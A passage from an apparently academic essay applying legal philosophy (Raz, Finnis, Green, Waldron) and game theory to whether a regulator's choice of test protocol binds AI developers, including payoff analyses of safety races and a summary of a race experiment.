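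Coordination fits this test well. Alder and Birch often fail to match when they guess, but they always match if both accept the regulator's choice. Birch has a reason to produce comparable results, and it is more likely to do so by following the regulator than by trying to work out the best protocol itself. Raz defends pre-emption by arguing that the regulator has already considered the merits of A and B, so Birch would count them twice if it weighed them again alongside the directive.

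He also held that authorities can secure coordination only if people defer to them instead of acting on their own view of the balance of reasons. *A Taxonomy of Legal Control* (2018) disputes this and treats coordination and authority as separate mechanisms. A law can change what one person does by changing how others behave, without that person deferring to anybody. Green doubts that cooperation often requires deference, and Donald Regan doubts that it is ever reasonable to disregard valid reasons completely.

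For Raz, coordination is only one ground of authority. In one of his examples, he works with tools that could injure passers-by, and he should obey the government's safety rules because the experts who wrote them know far more than he does. In another, everyone has barbecues in a beauty spot, and the damage is so bad that one person's restraint would make no difference. When the government bans barbecues except in a few places, he should obey because the ban may reverse the trend. Here the government has authority because it can get many people to stop at once, not because it knows better than he does.

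Raz bases the authority of safety rules for cars and medicines on expertise, and he says the law would have no authority over the greatest living expert on medicines in questions of their safety. An AI developer might claim the same exemption for its own systems. But even if Birch's engineers are right that B is the better protocol, their expertise won't make Alder use it. So a regulator that knows less than the firms could have authority to choose the protocol for published comparisons, but not to tell Birch which private tests will reveal most about its own model.

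Raz adds that officials have to keep coordinating rules simple enough for many people to understand and for courts to enforce. Someone who understands the situation may therefore have reason to do more than a rule requires, or no reason to follow a detail that exists only to keep the rule simple. On this account, Birch could be bound to report under A and also have good reason to run B's tests.

### Acting together despite disagreement

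Applying Raz's test requires knowing which reasons really apply to the firms, and firms and the public may disagree about that too. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from this kind of disagreement in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). As *The legal coordination game* explains, he thinks people reasonably disagree about justice and the common good as well as about how to live, but can't each just act on their own views. He calls the need for a common framework despite such disagreement "the circumstances of politics", and holds that law and political authority presuppose it.

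Suppose Alder thinks a protocol should focus on whether a system deceives its users, while Birch thinks it should focus on whether a system helps criminals. Each believes the other has its moral priorities wrong. But each would rather share the other's protocol than have every developer choose its own, because nobody could compare systems on either danger if developers used different protocols. On Waldron's argument, Birch has a reason to accept a protocol based on Alder's priorities even if it still thinks those priorities are wrong.

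People sometimes need an agreed answer even when they don't need it to coordinate their own conduct. *A Taxonomy of Legal Control* gives the example of rape. Courts need settled answers to disputed questions about the limits of criminal responsibility, but few people would use those answers to decide how to behave, and the idea of someone doing so is disturbing. Test protocols suit Waldron's argument better, because the developers themselves have to run the same test for their results to be comparable.

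Waldron also cares about how a decision is made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is among the critics who think Raz pays too little attention to fair procedure. In an elected legislature, the losing side has at least had its votes counted equally. Most regulators are unelected, so a regulator that wants to rely on Waldron's argument needs a mandate from a legislature. Giving firms and the public a proper hearing before it chooses a standard would also help.

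### Where the support runs out

None of these arguments gives a regulator authority to choose whatever it likes. *Determinatio* is a choice among acceptable alternatives, and Waldron's argument applies only to people who would rather share a scheme they dislike than have no shared scheme. In the developers' case, the regulator may therefore choose only from the acceptable protocols, which include even the clumsy protocol D.

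Raz's test is stricter in that a regulator that always picked D would fail it, if the payoffs capture all of Birch's reasons. Matching on D is worth only 1 to Birch, who can expect 1.875 from guessing between A and B. The test is more forgiving in that it applies to the regulator's choices in general, so a regulator that sometimes picks D can still pass. If the regulator picks D one time in ten, and otherwise picks A and B equally often, Birch can expect 3.7 by always following it. Birch should therefore follow it even when it picks D. Guessing would be better for Birch only if the regulator picked D more than about seven times in ten.

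Protocol C is outside the range because it would leave Birch worse off than having no standard, so coordination can't give Birch a duty to adopt it. If a statute required C, Finnis could still say that Birch should accept the burden in return for what it gets from other laws. But that argument would rest entirely on fairness, and a rule that favours Alder so heavily is hard to defend on those grounds. The point at which a rule loses support may also be vague. *A Taxonomy of Legal Control* supposes that a person who gains from others' compliance, and doesn't want to free-ride, will put up with a somewhat inefficient rule until the burden is too far out of proportion to the benefit.

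The same article uses the example of compulsory attendance at a rain dance to raise a difficulty for Finnis. He might say that the demand is too unreasonable to have moral force, but it is then unclear whether the community never had a coordination problem or still has an unsolved one. The numbered argument suggests an answer, since premise 1 is false if the dance brings no rain and serves no other worthwhile end, even if the majority wants everyone to attend.

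Premise 2 also matters when a protocol suits both firms but misses dangerous behaviour. If the purpose of testing is to warn the public, that protocol doesn't serve that purpose, so the regulator's choice creates no duty of this kind to use it. Counting the public as one of the parties gives the same result, since it may well be safer with no common standard than with one that gives false assurance.

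Firms would defeat the purpose of having an authority if they had to reopen the question of merit to find out whether a standard was in the range. Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), shows how they can avoid this. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be out by thousands, and no one could tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is plainly wrong, however small the error. Birch can likewise see, without deciding whether A is better than B, that C would leave it worse off than having no standard. This is harder for outsiders to see, and a firm that merely dislikes a standard has a strong incentive to claim that it is intolerable.

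### Companies as subjects

Finnis mentions manufacturers on the river bank, but he follows the reasoning of the farmer, a person whom the law will go on protecting through retirement, old age and illness. He treats fairness and friendship as parts of human flourishing, and a company doesn't flourish in that sense. Its directors and engineers are citizens like the farmer, so one could say that the duty falls on them. But directors who accept a loss for the sake of fairness are mostly giving up the shareholders' money, while the farmer gives up his own when he stops polluting.

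In other respects, the argument from fairness applies better to companies than to citizens. Raz doubted it partly because people can't refuse many of the law's benefits and never asked for them. Most citizens are born into a legal system, whereas a company's founders apply for limited liability and choose which markets to enter, knowing that regulation comes with them. This makes it harder for the company to say that the law forced benefits on it, though it doesn't commit the company to every standard a regulator might later invent.

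The service conception also carries over to companies fairly easily in one respect. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. This exception protects a person's choice of whom to marry, but it is hard to see why it would protect a company's choice of test protocol. It is less clear which reasons a company has. If its only reasons concern profit, a regulator serves it by making it more profitable, and a costly safety standard could easily fail Raz's test. If a company also has moral reasons not to endanger people, a regulator can help it act on those as well. For most safety standards, the authority view depends on companies having such moral reasons, and Raz's theory of authority doesn't by itself show that they do.

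Some critics think political authority also requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might provide one. In 1985 he had accepted that people who identify with a decent community can acquire a duty to obey its laws, much as friends acquire duties of loyalty, though nobody has to identify with one. A developer that sells its systems in dozens of countries is unlikely to have such a bond with each of them, and it cannot vote in them. Finnis's farmer accepts defeat partly because he expects to win another time, but Birch may lose every time if each new protocol is based on the last.

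Finnis's argument depends more on whether a standard has the force of law than on whether it applies to a company. His farmer has no sufficient reason to follow a publicity campaign against pollution, even one the government runs, because only a law ties this burden to the benefits he gets from everyone else's obedience. A voluntary framework for testing AI models, such as the one the White House announced in August, is more like the campaign than a law. A developer that disagreed with the framework might still follow it because its rivals did, but it would have no obligation to do so under Finnis's argument from fairness.

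## The view that coordination gives firms a reason but no duty

Leslie Green thinks coordination creates no duty even when a standard has the force of law. Green made the argument in 1983 and returned to it several times. Green's *Positivism and Conventionalism* (1999) lists Finnis, Chaim Gans and Gerald Postema among the theorists who tied law to coordination.

Green starts from the fact that a convention that solves a coordination problem already serves the interests of everyone who follows it. Once Alder uses A, Birch gets 3 from A and nothing from B, so Birch has enough reason to choose A without being under a duty or deferring to anybody.

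This is a problem for the authority view. If self-interest is enough to make firms comply, the regulator only has to get their attention. If it isn't, as when a developer could gain by skipping an expensive test, a duty would be useful, but coordination can't create one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Green for the point that law can solve some cooperation problems just by giving people information or changing their incentives.

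People often follow directions without thinking they owe anyone obedience. Green's *The Normativity of Law* gives the example of asking a passer-by for the nearest subway stop and being told, "Turn left at the next corner." Someone who turns right instead may get lost, but he hasn't wronged the passer-by.

### When a rival uses the other protocol

One way to test whether a reason depends on coordination is to remove the coordination and see whether the reason remains. Suppose the regulator names A, and Alder, which already preferred A, learns that Birch has signed a long contract with a customer who insists on B. Alder now gets 0 from A and 3 from B. If Alder cares only about comparable results, it should use B, even though it prefers A and the regulator recommended A. Any reason to use A that came from coordination alone has disappeared, so if Alder still has a duty to report under A, that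 duty must come from something else.

Crowe (2019), in *Coercion and the Prima Facie Duty to Obey the Law*, gives a similar example. The speed limit on Thomas Street is 50 kilometres per hour, but almost everyone drives at 70. Crowe thinks that, other things being equal, a motorist may well do best to keep up with the traffic, since this is generally safer. He quotes Lewis, who wrote that if he expected other Americans to drive on the left he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Crowe concludes that a legal rule gets its moral force from being the focal solution to a coordination problem, not merely from being law.

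Crowe assumes that nothing about the road makes 70 clearly unsafe. If driving slower might spare a pedestrian, the driver would have a reason to slow down whatever the other drivers did. Similarly, if A detects a danger that B misses, Alder has a reason to run A privately even while it publishes results under B. Alder still has that reason after the news about Birch, because the reason depends on A's merits.

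A defender of authority can accept all this. Finnis's argument already required that people generally follow the body, so he could agree that the regulator has no authority over test protocols when firms ignore it and still hold that it has authority when they follow it. Similarly, a promise binds until the person who received it releases the promisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral argument for the same condition. A legal system that can't enforce its rules can't assure law-abiding people that others won't take advantage of them, so it would be unjust to demand their obedience. Cases like Thomas Street therefore show that a duty based on coordination would depend on what others do, which isn't enough to support Green's view that coordination creates no duty.

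Green's case is stronger if we imagine the same coordination without a regulator. Suppose Alder uses A out of habit and no regulator has ever mentioned test protocols. Birch has the same payoffs as before, and so the same reason to use A. What a regulator says affects that reason only if it helped lead Alder to choose A. Raz made a similar point about the river when he imagined enthusiasts starting the clean-up without a law.

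Alder might still complain if Birch used B, because the mismatch would cost Alder 5. That harm matters morally, and Lewis's argument against breaking conventions relied on something like it. But Alder's complaint is about the harm to itself, and would be just as justified if the regulator had never existed.

Crowe also objects to Finnis's claim that a group can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. Customs coordinate people without either, and so do prices, which can combine more information about what people want than a central planner could collect.

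### A directive as evidence

A regulator's choice could give firms information even if it isn't a command they must obey. Donald Regan holds that a directive is evidence of the reasons people have, including reasons that depend on what others will do, and that it deserves only the weight it has as evidence. The economist Friedrich Hayek had a similar ideal, in which law would give people "merely additional information" to use in their decisions.

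Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder will use A. That is below the 62.5% Birch needs to choose A, so it plans to use B. The regulator then recommends A, and Birch knows that firms like Alder have followed four in five of the regulator's past recommendations. If Birch raises its estimate to 80%, A has an expected value of 2.4 and B has 1, so Birch should use A. If firms had followed only 55% of past recommendations, A would have an expected value of 1.65 and B 2.25, so Birch should stay with B. A trade journalist who predicted Alder's choices correctly nine times in ten would deserve more attention than the regulator, but nobody would say that Birch had a duty to obey the journalist.

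This view easily explains what happens when Birch learns that Alder has chosen B. The recommendation was indirect evidence of Alder's plans, and Birch now has direct evidence. If the recommendation was also evidence that A is the more accurate test, it remains evidence of that.

Crowe defends a weak prima facie duty to obey the law, meaning a presumption that people should act on unless the particular case rebuts it. He argues that in a minimally just community where people generally obey the law, the fact that a rule is law is some evidence that others will follow it and that it is reasonable. In one of his examples, a local government puts traffic lights in a bad place, where they slow traffic without making anyone safer. A driver should still stop at a red light, because predictable traffic rules matter more than the time lost. Birch might put up with a clumsy protocol for the same reason.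 But Crowe denies that law has authority and says people must judge each law for themselves, so his duty is much weaker than the one Finnis defends.

Treating a directive only as evidence leaves out part of what a regulator does. If the regulator discovers that Alder plans to use A and tells only Birch, it has given Birch evidence and nothing else. But if it publishes a recommendation to use A, it may cause Alder to do so.

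### A directive as a trigger

David Enoch's account fits this second case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch is one of the critics of Raz's pre-emptive reasons, and he holds that a directive changes the facts in a way that triggers reasons people already had. When a grocer raises the price of milk, for example, customers gain a reason to buy less of it because they already had a reason not to overspend. The grocer hasn't ordered anyone to buy less, so a customer who pays the higher price hasn't disobeyed.

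Birch had a standing reason to match Alder on any acceptable protocol. By getting Alder to use A, the regulator makes this a reason for Birch to use A. If Alder moves to B, it becomes a reason to use B, just as customers can go back to buying more milk when the price falls.

But a directive can trigger a duty too. If someone has promised to drive a friend to work whenever it rains, rain triggers a duty to do so, though rain has no authority over anyone. Enoch used triggering to explain how requests and orders give people reasons, and he didn't conclude that nobody has authority. The regulator's choice of A triggers a contractual duty if Birch has a contract to test under whichever protocol the regulator names, but a reason of self-interest if Birch only wants its results to be comparable with Alder's. So Enoch's account supports the sceptics only if they can show, as Green tries to, that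 wanting to coordinate doesn't involve a duty.

### Holding out

Green's claim that everyone already has an interest in following the standard is most convincing when firms choose once and know what the others will do. Firms that rank the protocols differently may have a reason to hold out.

Suppose the chosen protocol will last four years and the payoffs are annual. Birch gets 12 in total if it uses A from the start. If it insists on B for the first year while Alder uses A, both get nothing that year. If Alder then gives way, Birch gets 5 in each of the remaining years and ends with 15. If Alder doesn't, Birch joins it on A and ends with 9. Birch therefore expects to gain from holding out if it thinks Alder is more likely than not to give way. Alder ends with 9 if it gives way and 15 if it doesn't, compared with 20 if Birch had complied at once.

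A duty to accept the regulator's choice would prevent this contest, which is a serious point in favour of the authority view. But that doesn't establish the duty, because firms are normally free to cost their rivals money. Birch could cut its prices and hurt Alder just as badly without wronging it. A defender of the duty has to explain why holding out is different, perhaps because customers also lose when they can't compare results. That argument bases the duty on the harm to customers, with coordination explaining only how the harm comes about.

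### The cost of reopening the question

Another reply draws on Raz's idea of pre-emption. If Birch reconsiders A every time it publishes results, it loses much of the benefit of having a settled protocol. Suppose a full review reduces Birch's payoff by 0.5 and has a one in twenty chance of revealing something that makes switching worth 5. The expected benefit is only 0.25, so Birch should not do the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about personal autonomy, that people who give up their own judgement on some matters can gain time to think about more important ones.

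A sceptic can agree with all of this and call it a sensible policy. Birch may adopt the policy for its own benefit and drop it when the benefit ends, without owing the regulator an explanation. The policy also gives Birch no reason to stay with A once it has learned, at no cost, that Alder is using B. Hurd (2005), another sceptic, declines to argue that it is rational to follow rules when they require what reason would otherwise forbid, and asks readers to distrust anyone who argues this.

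Raz can agree about the significance of Alder's defection. His pre-emptive reasons replace only some competing reasons, and a regulator that chose A before Alder defected can't have taken the defection into account. If following the regulator would now make Birch less likely to get comparable results, the regulator's choice fails Raz's test for authority.

### Getting a new standard started

Loyalty to the regulator may matter most before firms know what to expect of one another. In a hypothetical group of eleven developers that haven't yet reported under either protocol, five have Alder's payoffs and six have Birch's. Each decides by counting how many of the other ten have already adopted A. If payoffs grow in proportion to the number of others using a protocol, the Alder-like firms will adopt A once four others have, and the Birch-like firms once seven have.

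If all the firms wait, none adopts A. But if four Birch-like firms adopt it at once because the regulator said so, the five Alder-like firms follow, and with nine firms using A, the last two adopt it as well. Four loyal Alder-like firms wouldn't be enough. The fifth Alder-like firm would join them, but the six Birch-like firms would see only five users of A and stay out. So the loyal firms that get A started have to be ones that wanted the other standard.

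This is the best of the practical arguments for a duty, but it shows only that it would be useful for some firms to believe they had one, and that belief could still be false. The firms could also coordinate without that belief. If a public announcement convinces every firm that the others will follow, no firm needs to count the others. Or each could sign a pledge to adopt A once seven others had signed. No firm would then risk adopting A alone, and the firms that signed would have a duty to keep their word.

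### Fairness, consent and democratic standing

That pledge is a form of consent, and Green thinks only consent could justify the state's claim to authority. In *The Authority of the State*, he also argues that theories based on convention, a social contract and community fail. He denies that people have a general obligation to obey the law.

A firm that has consented to a standard can still be bound by it after a rival chooses another. If Alder has promised to use the protocol the regulator names, it can't cancel the promise just because Birch's choice of B has made the promise less profitable to keep. A pledge that applies only if others comply would lapse, however. Developers that promised only one another to use A could all agree to move to B, but if they also promised the regulator, they would need its agreement too. A firm that has never signed anything has no duty of this kind. Arguing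 that any reasonable firm would have signed doesn't help the regulator much, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a firm would have agreed because it had good reasons to use A, those reasons already provide the justification, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to it.

Fairness gives a different answer, because if all Alder's rivals use B, nobody bears a burden under A for Alder to exploit. Fairness has more force when nine out of ten developers run an expensive test and the tenth benefits from the public's trust in the industry without running it. But the tenth could still raise Raz's objection that it never asked for the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a person who foolishly turns down a good life-insurance policy. Others still may not sign him up and bill him. Some philosophers answer that this objection fails for goods such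 as security, which everyone needs for an acceptable life, but an industry's good reputation is hardly one of those. The objection is also weaker if the firm, to avoid paying for the benefit, has talked itself into not wanting it.

If an elected legislature chose A, or gave the regulator the power to choose, its decision might deserve respect even when firms ignore it, but it is less clear what respect would require of Alder. Reporting only under A would make its results useless for comparison and wouldn't persuade Birch to switch. John Rawls's natural duty of justice suggests a more sensible response. It requires people to comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist if they can do so without too much burden on themselves. Alder might therefore publish under B and run A as well. If the second test reduced its payoff by 1,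 Alder would still have 2 of the 3 it gets from matching Birch. But the duty concerns institutions that justice requires, so it applies more readily to a test for serious danger than to one that only helps customers choose between products.

Coordination alone gives a firm a reason to do what the others do, and a regulator can change which standard the firm has reason to use by influencing the others or providing evidence of their plans. To show that a firm would wrong someone by refusing, the regulator needs to point to a promise, a fair scheme that others are already maintaining, a democratic decision or some harm to other people. A regulator that can't show any of these may still be entitled to enforce its standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can consistently hold that a government may coerce people while denying that all of them have a duty to obey. Birch could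 then have no duty to use A but still have no good complaint about being fined for using B.

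## The view that penalties, legal benefits or quality do the work

Birch may use A because it expects Alder to, but it may instead be avoiding a fine, gaining a legal advantage, deferring to a regulator it respects, or using the test it now thinks is better. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which supports the focal point theory, grants that other causes of compliance usually matter more than coordination, and suggests that this is partly why social scientists have ignored the focal effect.

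Birch reports under A whichever of these causes is responsible, so an outside observer can't identify the cause from that fact alone. Distinguishing the causes requires evidence that would differ depending on which one is responsible.

### Fines and inspections

The standard economic account of penalties comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Differences in costs and benefits are then enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, without assuming that offenders have unusual motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends easily to a firm that ignores a standard.

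If an offence brings in *Y*, the fine is *f* and the chance of conviction is *p*, the offender's expected utility is *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*), where U measures how much the offender values a given income. Raising either the fine or the chance of conviction makes the offence less attractive. For someone who cares only about the average result, a 10% chance of a fine of 20 deters as much as a certain fine of 2. People who dislike risk respond more to a bigger fine, and people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker reported that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect in American data on seven felonies, which suggested that the offenders liked risk. Companies may well have a different attitude to risk.

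Suppose the regulator fines developers that report under B, and the expected fine is 1. Let *p* now stand for the probability that Alder uses A. Birch expects 3*p* from A and 5(1 − *p*) − 1 from B, so it needs to be only 50% sure that Alder will use A, instead of 62.5%. An expected fine above 5 would make Birch use A whatever it thought Alder would do.

But a smaller fine can be enough. When both developers use B, Alder gets only 3, so an expected fine just above 3 makes Alder use A whatever Birch does. Birch can work this out, so it uses A too. Birch could truthfully say that it switched to match Alder, but without the fine it couldn't have been sure what Alder would do.

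One way to tell whether fines or coordination keep developers on A is to see what they do when inspections stop. Developers that want to match one another will stay on A, because each still expects the other to use it. If only the fine was keeping Birch on A, it will go back to B. This test works only if the developers notice that inspections have stopped, because a fine deters only through the risk that people perceive. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews the research on that perceived risk.

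### Legal advantages

A regulator can also reward firms that use its standard. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised product standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers gives signatories a similar but weaker benefit.

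If using A saved Birch 1 in legal costs, that would have the same effect on its choice as an expected fine of 1 for using B. Birch would benefit from the saving even if nobody else used A, which isn't true of a matching protocol. One test is therefore to look at a firm with nobody to match, such as the only maker of a specialised product that customers don't compare with anything else. If that firm adopts the standard as readily as the others do, coordination can't be its reason.

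Researchers could also look at what happens when a regulator withdraws the legal advantage. Developers that wanted only the legal saving will return to their old protocols, while those that want comparable results will stay. But even if developers stay, the saving may have mattered at the start by establishing a practice that no longer needs it. Adoption dates help show whether it did. If most developers moved when the advantage took effect, without waiting to see what their rivals did, the advantage probably attracted them. If each moved soon after learning that its rivals were moving, expectations about rivals probably mattered more.

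### Respect for the regulator

The psychologist Tom Tyler (1990) argues in *Why People Obey the Law* that people comply more because they think legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. *Obeying the Law in America* similarly describes people's main motives for everyday compliance as ethical, with legitimacy and morality the two most important. The economist Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and questions whether they are even the typical motive.

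People can consider an authority legitimate and still disagree with it. During the Vietnam War, some people who considered the American government legitimate fought regardless of their opinion of the war. A developer with the same attitude would use A because the regulator was entitled to choose it, even if the developer thought B was better and no rival would ever see its results.

Most of this evidence concerns individuals. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* cites perhaps the closest comparison with a regulated firm, the finding that tax authorities get more compliance when they treat people fairly and respectfully. Fair treatment could also affect a company's compliance, because its engineers and lawyers care about fairness and have some say in how willingly it cooperates. It is hard to know how much this matters when compliance is expensive and the directors are trying to limit spending.

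One could separate the effect of legitimacy from that of coordination by comparing a standard that a regulator chose after a fair hearing with an equally publicized one that it chose by tossing a coin. The theory of correlated equilibrium explains how firms could follow the standard chosen by coin toss. If they follow the fairly chosen standard much more often, the hearing has made firms more likely to comply.

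Its contribution might still be a change in expectations. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, note that the law's perceived legitimacy can make its message stand out among competing ones. Birch might have no respect for the regulator but use A because it believes Alder respects it. News that Alder had moved to B would be a good test of this explanation. A developer that was only predicting Alder's choice would leave A at once, whereas one that respected the regulator would have some inclination to stay.

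### The quality of the standard

Firms may also adopt a standard because it is good, or because they trust the regulator's experts to know that it is. Birch's engineers might read the regulator's technical report and decide they had been wrong about A.

Suppose researchers then show that A misses a danger that B detects. Developers that adopted A for its quality will want to drop it. Those that adopted it to match their rivals will keep publishing results under A until they expect the others to stop, but they may start running B privately. A developer's private tests are therefore good evidence of what it thinks of a protocol, though a firm that has to run A for publication may also use it internally to avoid paying for two tests.

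Another question is whether the firms would have followed if the regulator had chosen B. The coordination explanation predicts that they would have, as long as both protocols were acceptable. The merit explanation predicts that they would have done so only if B were the better protocol or they trusted the regulator's judgement. Both choices can seldom be observed in a real industry, because a regulator usually announces one standard and keeps to it. A single statute may also combine a fine, an expert committee's approval and front-page publicity. Researchers can separate these causes more easily in a laboratory. McAdams and Nadler, for instance, had a recommendation come from either a random spinner or a person chosen on merit.

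### Safety as a race

For evaluation standards, the dispute is over how much of firms' compliance is due to coordination. For safety standards, critics can make the more damaging objection that AI developers are in a race, so they face a prisoner's dilemma and have nothing to coordinate.

The objection became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify one obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

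In a prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning is correct. Let Alder and Birch each decide whether to run an expensive safety test, with these payoffs:

| | Birch complies | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder complies | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Alder skips | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Alder complies with probability *p*, complying is worth 4*p* to Birch and skipping is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more. An announcement that changes only *p* therefore does not change Birch's choice, and both developers skip.

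A penalty can change this. If *F* is the expected penalty for skipping, then skipping is worth 2 + 3*p* − *F*, and Birch does better by complying when *p* is above 2 − *F*. An expected penalty below 1 has no effect, because Birch would skip even if it were sure of Alder. A penalty above 2 makes both comply whatever they expect of each other. (At exactly 2, a developer that is sure its rival will skip is indifferent, and the slightest chance that the rival will comply tips it towards complying.)

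If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, both complying and both skipping are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a lone skipper gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get by complying. But if both skip, each gets 0.5, more than the 0 it would get by complying alone. Birch should comply if it thinks Alder is at least 50% likely to comply. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so an announcement that was useless before can now decide the outcome. McAdams's example of the landlord and the tenant works in a similar way.

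Such a penalty can also do harm. If the developers don't come to trust each other, they will keep skipping the test and get 0.5 each, down from 2 before the regulator intervened, and the public will be no safer.

A regulator can use a smaller penalty if its announcement is more convincing. Developers that give each other a 50% chance of complying need an expected penalty of 1.5 to comply. If the announcement raises that chance to 90%, an expected penalty of 1.1 is enough. This could save a lot of money on inspections and prosecutions.

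Expectations can matter even when the fine looks large enough to make each firm comply whatever the others do. Becker assumed that convicting a given share of offenders costs more when there are more of them, so a regulator with a fixed budget will convict a smaller share when many firms break the rules. If a regulator can prosecute one of two developers a year, for a fine of 3, a developer that skips alone is sure to pay and ends up with 2, so it would rather comply and get 4. If both skip, each has a 50% chance of paying and can expect 0.5, which is still better than complying alone. Both would comply if every violator were sure to be fined 3, but here they may both skip because each expects the other to skip too, which halves its own chance of being fined.

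This makes it harder to tell which cause produced compliance. With an expected penalty of 1.5, both developers would start skipping if the regulator abolished the fine or if each lost confidence in the other. A collapse in compliance after the fine was abolished would therefore not show that deterrence alone had sustained it. Comparing two countries with the same fines and the same chance of conviction but very different compliance would be more informative. Becker's account would have to attribute the gap to differences in the firms' costs, benefits or willingness to break the law. If the firms were alike in those respects, different expectations of one another would be the more natural explanation.

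### When the race goes on

Developers usually make a safety decision more than once. Suppose Alder and Birch play the original game once a year, with no penalty, and after each year they play again with probability *d*. Each runs the test until the other skips it, and then never runs it again.

A developer that keeps complying gets 4 a year, or 4/(1 − *d*) on average over the whole game. One that skips gets 5 in the first year and 2 a year after that, for a total of 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good if *d* is 1/3 or more. If it takes two years to discover the skipping, the developer that skips gets 5 in both years before the other retaliates, and *d* has to be at least about 0.58. Firms can therefore keep up a costly safety practice without a regulator if they care enough about the future and can see what their rivals are doing.

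It is also stable for both developers to skip every year, so expectations matter again. The developers also have to agree on what complying means. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* cites a 1993 paper by Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast for this point and illustrates it with people who fish in the same bay. If they all take as much as they can, the stock will collapse. They could prevent this by limiting the number of licences, each person's catch, or the number of fishing days. Everyone might prefer any of these rules to having none but disagree about which is best, and unless they settle on one, nobody can tell who is cheating.

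The same thing could happen to two developers that both want to be careful. Alder might think that care means hiring an outside auditor before releasing a model, while Birch might think it means pausing training for a month. If each follows only its own rule, each will conclude that the other is cheating and give up its own precautions. A regulator can prevent this without fining anyone by naming one of the two rules, although the developer that wanted the other rule will be disappointed, as Birch was when the regulator chose protocol A.

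In a prisoner's dilemma, a regulator's announcement can't help firms cooperate if they meet only once or care little about the future. When they meet repeatedly, they can use the announcement to agree on what to cooperate on. It still can't help if the rule would leave one of them worse off than if no firm followed it, or if breaches stay secret for too long.

### An experiment with a simulated race

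Nobody has measured the payoffs of real AI developers, so it is unclear which of these games they are playing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built an artificial race in which they could set the payoffs. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

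In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything. The chance of this depended on how often they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups.

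The researchers first analysed the game with only two strategies, playing Safe in every round or playing Unsafe in every round. With a maximum risk of 60%, two Safe players can expect payoffs of 59 each and two Unsafe players about 27 each. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player can expect about 5 and the Unsafe player about 49, so each does best by matching the other. Mutual Safe play and mutual Unsafe play are both stable when the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%. Below that range, only mutual Unsafe play is stable. Above it, only mutual Safe play is stable, so a private risk can have the same effect as a fine.

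Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%. The simple model would suggest much more Safe play at 90% than at 60%. By its payoffs, a player who cares only about average winnings should play Safe at 60% if the opponent is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that a higher maximum risk would lead to more Safe play. The comparison between 60% and 90% didn't support this.

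Part of the explanation may be that players could change course during the race. The researchers added two strategies that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe was then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because an opponent can win by half a step, at very little risk, by playing Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the only equilibria had both players choosing Unsafe throughout. At 90%, the only equilibrium had both players starting with Safe and then copying each other. The coordination problem therefore depends on assuming that players commit to one kind of development for the whole race.

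The participants did pay attention to each other. When a participant had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that people take risks because they expect their rivals to, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

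The experiment is also an imperfect model of a safety race. In any single round, two Unsafe players earned more than two Safe ones, so the round wasn't a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always chose Unsafe did worse than two who always chose Safe only because the risk built up over the rounds, and only if its maximum was above about 13%. That risk fell entirely on the winner who had taken it, whereas an AI accident could hurt rivals and the public. The experiment had no regulator, so its results can't show whether an announcement from one would have helped.

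### Slowing down without a regulator

In Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed between the two. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh call it "pacing" when the firms advance together at the speed of safety research.

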